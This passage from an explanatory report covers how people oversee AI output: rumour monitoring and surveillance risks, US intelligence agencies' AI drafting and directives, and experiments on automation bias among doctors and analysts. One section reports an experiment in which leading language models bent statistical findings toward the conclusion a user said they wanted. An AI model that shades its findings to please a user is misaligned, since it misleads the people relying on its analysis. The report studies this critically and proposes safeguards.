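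A new prompt can have the same effect, for instance by starting to include jokes. Pinterest records each version of its prompts and periodically relabels older content to keep the figures comparable. The human checks need repeating too. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses a single set of human labels to correct monthly figures from 17.7 million tweets. This assumes that the model makes the same errors throughout, which may not hold if new slang or a new subject of argument appears.

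A rumour can also appear to fade because a platform has withdrawn its data. iVerify, a fact-checking system from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), used a Facebook tool called CrowdTangle to follow public posts, according to UNDP's *AI-powered fact-checking tool iVerify, piloted during Zambia election, shows global promise*. Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Plotting each source separately and marking the dates of such changes helps readers distinguish a lost source from a fading rumour.

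Coordinated accounts can make a rumour seem more widespread than it is, since 500 posts from one office can look like 500 worried people. Identical wording and timing are clues, and field staff can ask whether anyone in the camp has heard the story. A rise in posts may also reflect the news. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined health posts that X users had flagged as misleading and linked sudden jumps in their number to major health events at the time. Reports to a rumour hotline can also mislead, because advertising the hotline brings in more of them.

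### What the evaluations measured

The EARS evaluation tested how well the system sorted posts into 41 topics, such as "immunity" and "modes of transmission". It didn't test whether the system could detect a growing rumour. Compared with human labels, precision was 68% and recall 82% in English. In Spanish they were 45% and 65%, so on average more than half of the posts in a Spanish category didn't belong there. The system did better than a keyword search in both languages. In Mexico, it produced about 29 alerts per category over 15 months, or around 18 a week across all topics. White and colleagues don't report how many of these alerts proved useful, but they conclude that analysts must interpret the data before anyone acts on it.

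In the Ugandan radio project, people did most of the sorting. They reviewed 80,166 keyword matches and found about 96% irrelevant, including more than 18,000 from adverts. A search for floods could turn up "a flood of accusations". A pilot on malaria found little, perhaps because Luganda has no specific word for the disease and the team had to search for "fever". UN Global Pulse later used the tool for COVID-19. Its *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation* credits the work with raising public trust and vaccination, but the support for this large claim is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, there are no precise measures of impact.

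South Africa's social listening reports followed guidelines from the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a WHO network. In *Managing an infodemic in the global south*, Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 of these reports from 2021 to 2023 and counted 964 instances of misinformation and 573 recommended actions. The misinformation count shows how often the reports mentioned false claims, not how many people heard them. The review doesn't assess whether the recommended actions worked.

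iVerify gives people a larger role. Claims arrive from software and from the public, and fact-checkers then contact the people or institutions named in a story, as UNICC, the UN's computing centre, describes. Software matches new posts with claims that someone has already checked. After an evaluation of its use in Kenya's 2022 election, UNDP (2023) advised launching the system six to nine months before a vote and training fact-checkers at least six months ahead. The indicators it proposes for future projects mostly count activity, such as stories verified and shared, and do not include the software's error rates. An Armenian version opened before the June 2026 election, according to EU4Armenia's *Tackling disinformation* (2026).

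Internews, a nonprofit that supports local media, uses a method for responding to rumours that doesn't rely on measuring how fast they spread. It developed the method in Liberia during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to the introduction to a guide by Fluck. Internews' *Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context* (2019) lists four tasks: recording rumours, checking them, answering the community and passing its concerns to aid agencies. During the pandemic, one Internews project collected close to 6,000 rumours in 12 languages, according to Internews' *COVID-19 Rumor Bulletins*. Such a collection can't show whether a rumour grew by 10% or 30%, but an agency often doesn't need to know, because it should answer a rumour that keeps women away from the wells in either case.

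### When listening becomes surveillance

Critics can fairly object that social listening is a form of surveillance. Combrink and colleagues call the South African reports part of a "communication surveillance strategy", and list WhatsApp monitoring among the sources. People who share their fears about a vaccine in a WhatsApp group are not addressing the health ministry. In a war, a map of which districts distrust which armed group would be valuable to either side. The organisation that decides what counts as misinformation may also be the one that people are complaining about. For example, one Ugandan broadcast in the radio project's data accused doctors of refusing to treat patients who had "voted badly", and a government might prefer to classify that accusation as a rumour.

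Defenders reply that they use public material and study trends rather than individuals. In Uganda, Global Pulse restricted access to the recordings, discarded irrelevant ones and released no raw data. Germany's public health institute screened 42 possible data sources for usefulness and data-protection risk and kept 16, according to *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany*. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and never to act against a user. Refusing to listen also has risks, because an agency that hears nothing about the tablets can't reassure anyone or find out that a batch really is contaminated.

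This is a good reply for a radio phone-in, where callers know that strangers are listening, but it is much weaker for private groups. Removing names doesn't protect a village if the report says that the village distrusts the army. Some checks against false trends also require closer monitoring. For example, finding coordinated accounts means examining who posted what, and White and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the accounts that amplify a story would have to be balanced against privacy.

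Asking people to bring rumours forward avoids much of this. In South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a project described by Humanitarian Grand Challenge (2025) took reports from the public, and trained local moderators checked them. In the IFRC chapter, Ila Schoop Rutten of the CDAC Network, which promotes two-way communication in crises, argues that aid agencies should build a relationship between equals instead of extracting data. The people who come forward aren't a random sample, so the agency can't reliably measure how far a rumour has spread, but that matters little if it only needs to know which rumours to answer. An agency that still wants to monitor private conversations shouldn't collect the data unless it could refuse to hand them to the local police or army.

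## Who makes the judgement when intelligence analysts use AI?

An aid agency tracking rumours mostly needs to know which ones to answer, but intelligence analysts must decide what is probably true, often from a few conflicting reports. American agencies now use AI at several points in this work, and the CIA plans to have it help draft the main conclusions. The analyst will still be responsible for the finished assessment, but someone who only edits the wording of a draft may never have weighed the evidence behind it.

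### From raw reports to an assessment

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists the traditional stages of intelligence work as collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. Agencies collect reports, then translate, transcribe and sort them. Analysts weigh the results, write an assessment and send it to officials or commanders. The translation and summarising errors that affect asylum cases can also occur during processing, before an analyst reads the material.

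A raw report is one source's claim, while an assessment is a judgement that the agency stands behind. In this invented example, an analyst has three reports about an army brigade stationed near a border:

- A human source heard from a cousin at a supply depot that the brigade must be ready to move by the end of the month.
- A satellite image shows forty lorries outside the barracks. About as many stood there last spring, before an exercise.
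- A local news site, citing "a depot worker", says the brigade will cross the border.

A careful analyst might write, "The brigade is likely preparing to move, perhaps for an exercise like last spring's. Our confidence is low because two of the three reports may come from the same depot worker." A language model might write, "The brigade is preparing to cross the border by the end of the month, according to human reporting, satellite imagery and local media."

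The model's version is shorter and sounds better sourced. A reviewer who looks up the three reports will find that they all exist and each fits part of the sentence.

### Four standards under strain

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the analytic tradecraft standards that American intelligence agencies must follow, which cover sourcing, stating uncertainty, weighing alternatives and reaching judgements. The standards date from 2007 and followed the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A main aim of such standards is to counter cognitive biases, according to *The Limits of Intuition* in War on the Rocks. Drafting with AI makes four of the standards harder to meet.

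| Standard | What the analyst must do | What the model's sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe how good each source is | Presents three sources as agreeing, though two may be one person |
| Uncertainty | State how likely the judgement is and why it might be wrong | Turns "likely preparing" into "is preparing" |
| Evidence and judgement | Separate what sources reported from what the analyst concludes | Joins a date from one report to a border crossing from another |
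| Alternatives | Consider other explanations | Drops the exercise |

Directive 203 gives words of probability fixed meanings, so "likely" means a 55–80% chance. An editor who asks a colleague why a judgement is "likely" and not "very likely" usually learns something about the evidence. A language model will also generate a new explanation when asked, but that explanation may have little to do with how the word got into the draft.

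The standard on alternatives is probably the easiest to appear to meet. A model can list three rival explanations in seconds, and the draft will look compliant even if nobody has searched for evidence that would distinguish an exercise from an invasion.

Human analysts break these standards too. A tool that flagged the depot worker's appearance in two of the reports, or marked every sentence without a source, could improve an ordinary draft. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that methodological rigour should set intelligence agencies apart from organisations that optimise for speed and scale. AI can support that rigour by checking an analyst's work. The standards are hardest to meet when the AI writes the first draft and the analyst reviews it.

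### Intelligence that no human has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, circulates some products that no person has handled. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said these products now have a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label also shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Software also writes the label. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to do this routinely, and wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at.

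It is better for readers to know that these products have no human in the loop, but labelling them leaves readers to do the checking. A commander who sees the label can ask more questions, as Whitworth hopes, if there is time and someone to ask. NGA would not release the full text of the disclosures, so outsiders can't tell whether they include error rates.

The practice is easier to defend for images than for assessments. Anyone with the image can check a count of forty lorries, but they can't use it to check a judgement about what the brigade intends to do. Whitworth also accepted that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

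A 2024 study by Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), based at the Alan Turing Institute, examined how intelligence produced with AI should be presented to senior officials. It found that AI could help analysts handle the volume of information, but could also make their assessments more uncertain and the limits of those assessments harder to explain. CETaS recommended keeping assessments readable for people without technical training and providing details of a system's performance on request. This suits busy ministers, but relies on them knowing when to ask for those details.

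### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. This happened in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted Ellis's speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

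The two words could describe a report in which an analyst reached the conclusion and software helped to write it up, or one in which software produced the conclusion and an analyst, at most, approved it. Ellis's remarks, as Defense One reports them, do not make clear which happened.

Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the CIA wants to build into its analysis software in the coming years. They would sort incoming material, flag trends for analysts to review, edit text and check drafts against tradecraft standards. They would also help draft key judgements, the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, which may be all that a busy official reads. Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

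This is hard to reconcile with having a model draft key judgements. Choosing between "is preparing to cross the border" and "may be preparing for an exercise" is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a draft has to find reasons to change the phrase, rather than reasons to choose it in the first place. Ellis did not describe any rule requiring analysts to go back to the raw reports before accepting a drafted judgement. If the same model drafts the text and checks it against the standards, it may well miss faults that it introduced.

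The CIA's longer-term plan would put people further from the evidence. Ellis expects that within ten years officers will manage teams of AI agents, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". According to the think tank's account, this would free officers from routine sifting to concentrate on critical thinking and difficult judgements. That could happen, but analysts also get to know their sources by sifting, for example by learning from many reports which subjects an informant exaggerates.

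The agency's leaders have since emphasised speed more. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency has "to move fast". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that Ratcliffe promised to correct course along the way. Ratcliffe is right that waiting is also risky, because a warning that arrives after the brigade has crossed the border is useless. But the agency can correct course only if it finds out about its mistakes. An analyst who wrongly predicts an invasion this month will know by the next, but may never find out about misjudging a foreign leader's private intentions.

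*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. Clayton's office issues the analytic standards for all the intelligence agencies, so one official now oversees those standards and leads wider discussions of technology and economic policy. It's too early to know what this will mean for analysts.

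Some officials may stop waiting for an analyst. The CIA's OSIRIS tool summarises open sources and lets users question a chatbot. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* cites OSIRIS as proof that policymakers can begin to interact with intelligence directly, so that it becomes "the environment in which they decide". The article also predicts that trusted analytic judgement will become more valuable as information moves faster. That may happen, but officials who already have a fluent answer from a chatbot have less reason to wait for a better one from an analyst.

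### What the directives require

Directive 505 is the American intelligence agencies' main AI policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. Four requirements in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bear directly on an analyst's work:

- Staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
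- Recipients must learn, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Agencies can skip this for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.
- Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings "when appropriate".
- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow the standards in Directive 203 and the sourcing rules in Directive 206.

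The third requirement gives analysts a power but doesn't require them to use it, so it doesn't by itself keep a human in the loop. Accountability may partly make up for this, because analysts who will be blamed for an error have a reason to look for it. It works less well when nobody can tell whether the analyst or the software introduced the error.

The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and to test for unexpected changes in performance. That should help when a supplier replaces the model behind a tool, a problem the Home Office faces. But agencies can waive the minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days. Only the directive's risk-management rules apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes foreign news stories into a free chatbot may therefore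 have no duty under Directive 505 to tell readers about it.

A separate standard for open sources may cover that case. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024, and according to Federal News Network, it sets out how to cite public and commercial information, including AI-generated reporting and the output of generative AI. It applies to purely open-source reports and to assessments that combine open and secret sources. Analysts must describe their sources, including whether they are credible, and agencies should limit sharing of unevaluated open-source data. Companies and universities can read the standard and train people to use it, which they could not do with its secret 2017 predecessor.

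A citation of this kind would show that a chatbot produced a passage, but not whether the passage is true. In the invented example, it might also make the depot worker harder to trace, because the reader would see the AI tool as the source and not the news site it drew on.

It is unclear whether Directive 505 still applies in full. After President Trump took office, ODNI amended it to reflect the repeal of an order on diversity, but described the changes as technical. This suggests the new administration at first meant to keep the rest. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced the Biden memorandum. Parts of Directive 505, including its impact assessments and minimum risk practices, are based on the Biden memorandum. The four requirements for analysts do not refer to that memorandum, so they could still apply without it. It is also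 unclear whether ODNI has changed the open-source standard since 2024.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt AI faster and places accountability with agency heads and commanders in the chain of command. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz both view the memo fairly favourably. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, explains that systems must be secure, tested before use, monitored while they run and easy to shut off when they go wrong. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

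EPIC, a privacy group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Much of this dispute is about surveillance, weapons and control over AI companies, and none of it helps much with the brigade's problem. A system can pass every security and reliability test and still write "is preparing" where the evidence supports "likely preparing", and the commander accountable for the result may have no way of noticing.

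### The argument in the CIA's journal

Contributors to the CIA's journal disagree about whether changing too slowly or too fast is the greater danger. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without radical change intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it, and proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence", along with new investments and policies. The warning goes back at least to 2023, when Schlickenmaier argued in *Agile Analysis* that intelligence was becoming more widely available outside government. That article proposed a seven-step process in which analysts and collection experts work in teams with data engineers and software developers.

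Officials can buy satellite images and ask a commercial chatbot about a border crisis. If intelligence agencies take a week to answer a question, those officials will rely on sources that follow no tradecraft standards, and the agencies' careful work will protect nobody if the officials have stopped reading it.

In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error that would alert a manager. Edmondson recommends that analysts choose their "posture" explicitly, which presumably includes deciding when to give up speed for depth.

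Edmondson is writing about digital systems in general, but the argument is stronger for AI, which can influence an analyst before there is a draft to review. Suppose the analyst begins by asking a model for the main questions about the brigade, and it suggests asking when the brigade will cross the border, by which route and in what strength. The analysis that follows may be accurate and well sourced, yet nobody has asked whether the brigade will cross at all. A reviewer comparing the text with its sources would find nothing wrong. Models also tend to offer the most common interpretation, which is a weakness in work where serious mistakes often come from an assumption that everyone shares.

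New analysts may be affected most. They learn largely by defending drafts to senior colleagues, who ask where a claim came from and what else could explain it. If software writes the draft, the new analyst has less to defend and gets less practice at the questions a reviewer needs to ask. An agency might not notice the loss until those analysts become reviewers ten years later.

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Officials can't attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they delegate both the observation and the interpretation to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who lets AI interpret the reports is passing on a job that someone else delegated. That may be reasonable for counting lorries. For a judgement about war, the official has presumably chosen to rely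 on the analyst's expertise, and ought to know if the analyst has relied on something else.

The two sides are largely compatible. An agency could use AI to speed up translation, sorting and searching while requiring analysts to write down their own view of the evidence before seeing a model's. The agency would lose some of the time that AI drafting is expected to save, and the journal's debate is ultimately about whether agencies can spare that time.

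### When the prompt contains the answer

Analysts often begin with a hypothesis, and an experiment shows how much including it in a prompt can matter. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The task was unrelated to intelligence work. Allen and Peterson created five years of price data for 50 fictional hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, and asked the models whether mergers raise prices.

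Allen and Peterson knew the right answer because they had made the data. Prices rose by 7–10% in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average of 4.17% by the end of the period. The increases were gradual, and the data also contained seasonal swings and unrelated price shocks, so a model needed sound statistical methods to find the increases. A competent but simpler analysis that averaged over the whole period would give about 2%.

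Each model received the same data with three requests. The neutral request began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger", the second "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and the third "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Most models answered each request 30 times, but Google's answered 15 times because they cost far more to run. Including a second version of the data, relabelled as shops and revenue, there were 2,160 responses.

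The best-performing models' estimates generally moved in the direction the user wanted. The third request strongly reduced the price effect that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported. Allen and Peterson measured the shift as a share of the neutral estimate, so a model going from 4% to 1% would score 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted most. The retail data showed the same overall pattern.

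Allen and Peterson argue that a model could help a user who wants to "show" something by presenting the findings sympathetically, or suggesting other analyses, without changing the findings themselves. This is their answer to the objection that such a user has asked for advocacy, so the models only did as they were told. Their answer seems right for intelligence work, where an official needs to know what the evidence supports even when it's unwelcome.

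The apparent trade-off between accuracy and stability is less certain than the shift itself. Fourteen models from four companies are a small sample for identifying a trend, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The experiment also had no human participants, so it doesn't show that models shift more than people do. Allen and Peterson cite an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same dataset and reached noticeably different results. Weighing three conflicting reports also differs from estimating a price effect, though the looser evidence probably gives a model more room to shift its conclusions.

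An analyst who prompts a model with "Show that the brigade is preparing to invade" risks getting the hypothesis back as if it were a finding. The risk is greater if the analyst treats the model's answer as a second opinion, because that counts the same belief twice. A reviewer who receives only the finished text can't see that the prompt asked for this conclusion. Even links from each statement to its source passage would not reveal evidence that the model played down.

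The analyst can guard against this with fairly little effort by first asking a neutral question, then requesting the best case for each side. If the conclusion changes with the wording, the analyst shouldn't rely on it. Such a change doesn't prove that the evidence is ambiguous, since the hospital data had a correct answer throughout.

Proposals for new tradecraft include recording prompts and marking which parts of an assessment came from AI. Directive 505 calls for agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, but it doesn't mention prompts. Other proposals are to require dissent and devil's advocacy, use several models alongside human judgement, train analysts in the faults of AI, and keep audit logs so agencies can trace a wrong assessment to its cause.

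The hospital experiment supports recording prompts, because the prompt was the only thing that changed. It gives less support to using several models, because the top models from all four companies shifted in the same direction. An analyst who puts the same leading question to each of them could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Devil's advocacy should work better if the person arguing the other side starts from the raw reports rather than the AI draft.

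### What researchers have measured

Researchers have tested AI's ability to collect and analyse intelligence far more than its effect on the final assessment. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found relatively little on verification, reporting and decision support. More than 20 of the studies listed fabrication as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system fabricated information. It reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

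Results also depend on the type of test. In one study in the review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. Another study based its test on analysts' actual work, which involves sorting unstructured reports, searching for context and writing up findings. None of the models it tested described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and may do well on both tests, but a high score on multiple-choice questions would still be poor evidence of how a model would perform on a test based on analysts' work.

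Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had tested AI agents only under benign conditions. This is a serious gap for intelligence work, where the people under observation have strong reasons to mislead. A government that knows its rival uses AI to read local news could plant the depot worker's story on ten websites, and a model that counts sources would assign the story more confidence with each copy. An analyst could be fooled too, but might at least wonder why all ten sites cited the same anonymous worker.

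The review concludes that for now AI should support collection and sorting, while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and advice to decision-makers. This is a sensible default, but it rests mainly on the lack of evidence for giving AI a larger role. Palmieri and colleagues selected the studies partly by expert judgement, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. The CIA plans to go beyond this default by having AI help draft key judgements, which would bring it into the stages that researchers have studied least.

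### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the officers looked at and for how long. If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewers had the authority to reject each name but too little time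 to find a reason to.

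## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI output?

Reviewers miss errors even when they have plenty of time, though they are bound to miss some if they have only twenty seconds for each decision. When most outputs are right, checking seems to achieve little, and a finished draft gives reviewers an answer before they have worked out their own. Many reviewers also don't know enough about the case to see the mistake. Most of the experiments involve doctors, because researchers can score answers to medical cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about caseworkers and aid workers.

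The ideas of automation complacency and automation bias are older than language models. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting it without independent checks), and explained both by how people divide limited attention. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on software that advises clinicians. They proposed measuring automation bias by counting only cases where someone abandoned a right answer for the system's wrong one. The rate was 6–11% in the studies they reviewed.

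### A run of correct outputs

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
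|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are among the largest in the field. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from seeing those first and how much from having a suggestion at all.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, and varied whether one, three or five attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

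People therefore relied on the tool more when they had seen fewer errors, but they adjusted surprisingly little. Someone who expected a 90% success rate should have bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should have bid up to 25. That is a difference of 20 cents, but the actual difference was 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own ability. Failures on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The experiment measured willingness to use AI, not the ability to catch its errors, but it suggests that if a summariser gets something as easy as a date wrong, a caseworker may not become much warier of the next summary.

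This kind of trust is partly reasonable. A caseworker who finds that ten summaries match their transcripts has some evidence that the tool is reliable, but would be wrong to treat the eleventh as if someone had already checked it.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI, a working image-analysis program, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

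When participants revised their estimates, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 compared with 0.55). Moving halfway towards good independent advice is sensible, and on average the new estimates were closer to the truth. But participants still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though less strongly.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Although the AI improved the average estimate, participants followed it from the correct side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct one in 29.

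The 7% effect is small, in line with the older studies, but hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, so the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong. But people's visual estimates vary from week to week, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

The pathology staff had judged each image before they saw the AI's answer. Someone who reads an AI summary before opening the transcript has no earlier judgement to weigh against it, so the anchoring effect could be stronger.

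### Time pressure and workload

Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Participants gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 19 times out of 280, both with the countdown and without it. When they were misled, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases, chance could explain the difference. The evidence is stronger that participants relied on the AI more under time pressure. They moved 54% of the way towards its estimate when hurried and 48% when they had time, a statistically significant difference.

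Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and some found that hurried people relied on automation less. A countdown also differs from a backlog because it limits the time for one image. A caseworker with forty files waiting decides how to divide the day and can save the most time on files that look finished, and an AI summary makes a file look more finished. A heavy caseload over several months probably matters more than a ten-second limit, but its effect is much harder to test.

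### Polish and citations

In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee GPs in Germany described fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse. Researchers have better evidence about citations, which also make a text look reliable.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 doctors first answered 16 questions without the assistant. They then saw its answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23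 right ones.

In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The result still suggests that source-linked summaries may not solve the problem, because these doctors looked at the sources and were asked to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also reports that controlled experiments have found that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support.

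### Not knowing enough to check

Experience partly protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment, and the more experienced pathology staff also relied less on the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An officer who reviews a translation from Pashto but can't read the language is an extreme case.

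Reviewers who know how AI fails still need to know the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

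| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 22 | 22 |
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the average gap in reasoning scores was 14 points. This includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation may have been larger.

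No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that one group didn't get rather than bad advice that it followed. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. But 20 hours of training is more than most aid workers are likely to receive, and it clearly wasn't enough. In a similar trial with 72 doctors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that accuracy cues, including a rating for each recommendation, raised scores by 7.6 points. Doctors could apparently use their knowledge better when they knew which answers to doubt.

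### Who is supposed to catch the error?

When several people handle an output, each may assume that somebody else has checked it. A specialist who samples the Home Office's summaries may rely on caseworkers to read the transcripts, while the caseworkers may rely on the specialist to filter out bad summaries. A trial description on Veeva, a clinical trials site, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT-4o. This is a hypothesis, and it has much less experimental evidence than anchoring does.

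Reviewers also miss errors when one person is responsible for the text. Clinicians who sign medical notes drafted by software answer for the content but often lack the time and training to check facts, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. In a 2025 study of a similar task, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and put errors in four of the drafts. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35–45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one flawed reply, according to Medical Economics. Each doctor alone decided what to send, though they knew that no real patient would read it.

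*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the doctors caught factual errors and missing content about equally often, between a quarter and a third of each. A reply to a patient is short, and doctors know from their training what a safe one should contain, which may be why this result seems to contradict the idea that missing content is harder to notice. A caseworker has no comparable way of knowing that a summary has left out a police officer's warning on page 37 of the transcript.

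### Losing the skill to check

New intelligence analysts may never learn to question a draft if software writes it, and experienced reviewers may lose that skill. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes this as a long-term risk from having fewer opportunities to practise, rather than an immediate effect of using AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills to language models differs from losing mental arithmetic to calculators, which is often cited as a loss that did little harm. Calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill, they argue, while language models are less reliable and can replace several connected skills, including critical reasoning and judgement. Better models narrow the gap in reliability, but they can still replace those connected skills. An office that needs people to catch a model's remaining mistakes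 still needs people who could have done the work without it.

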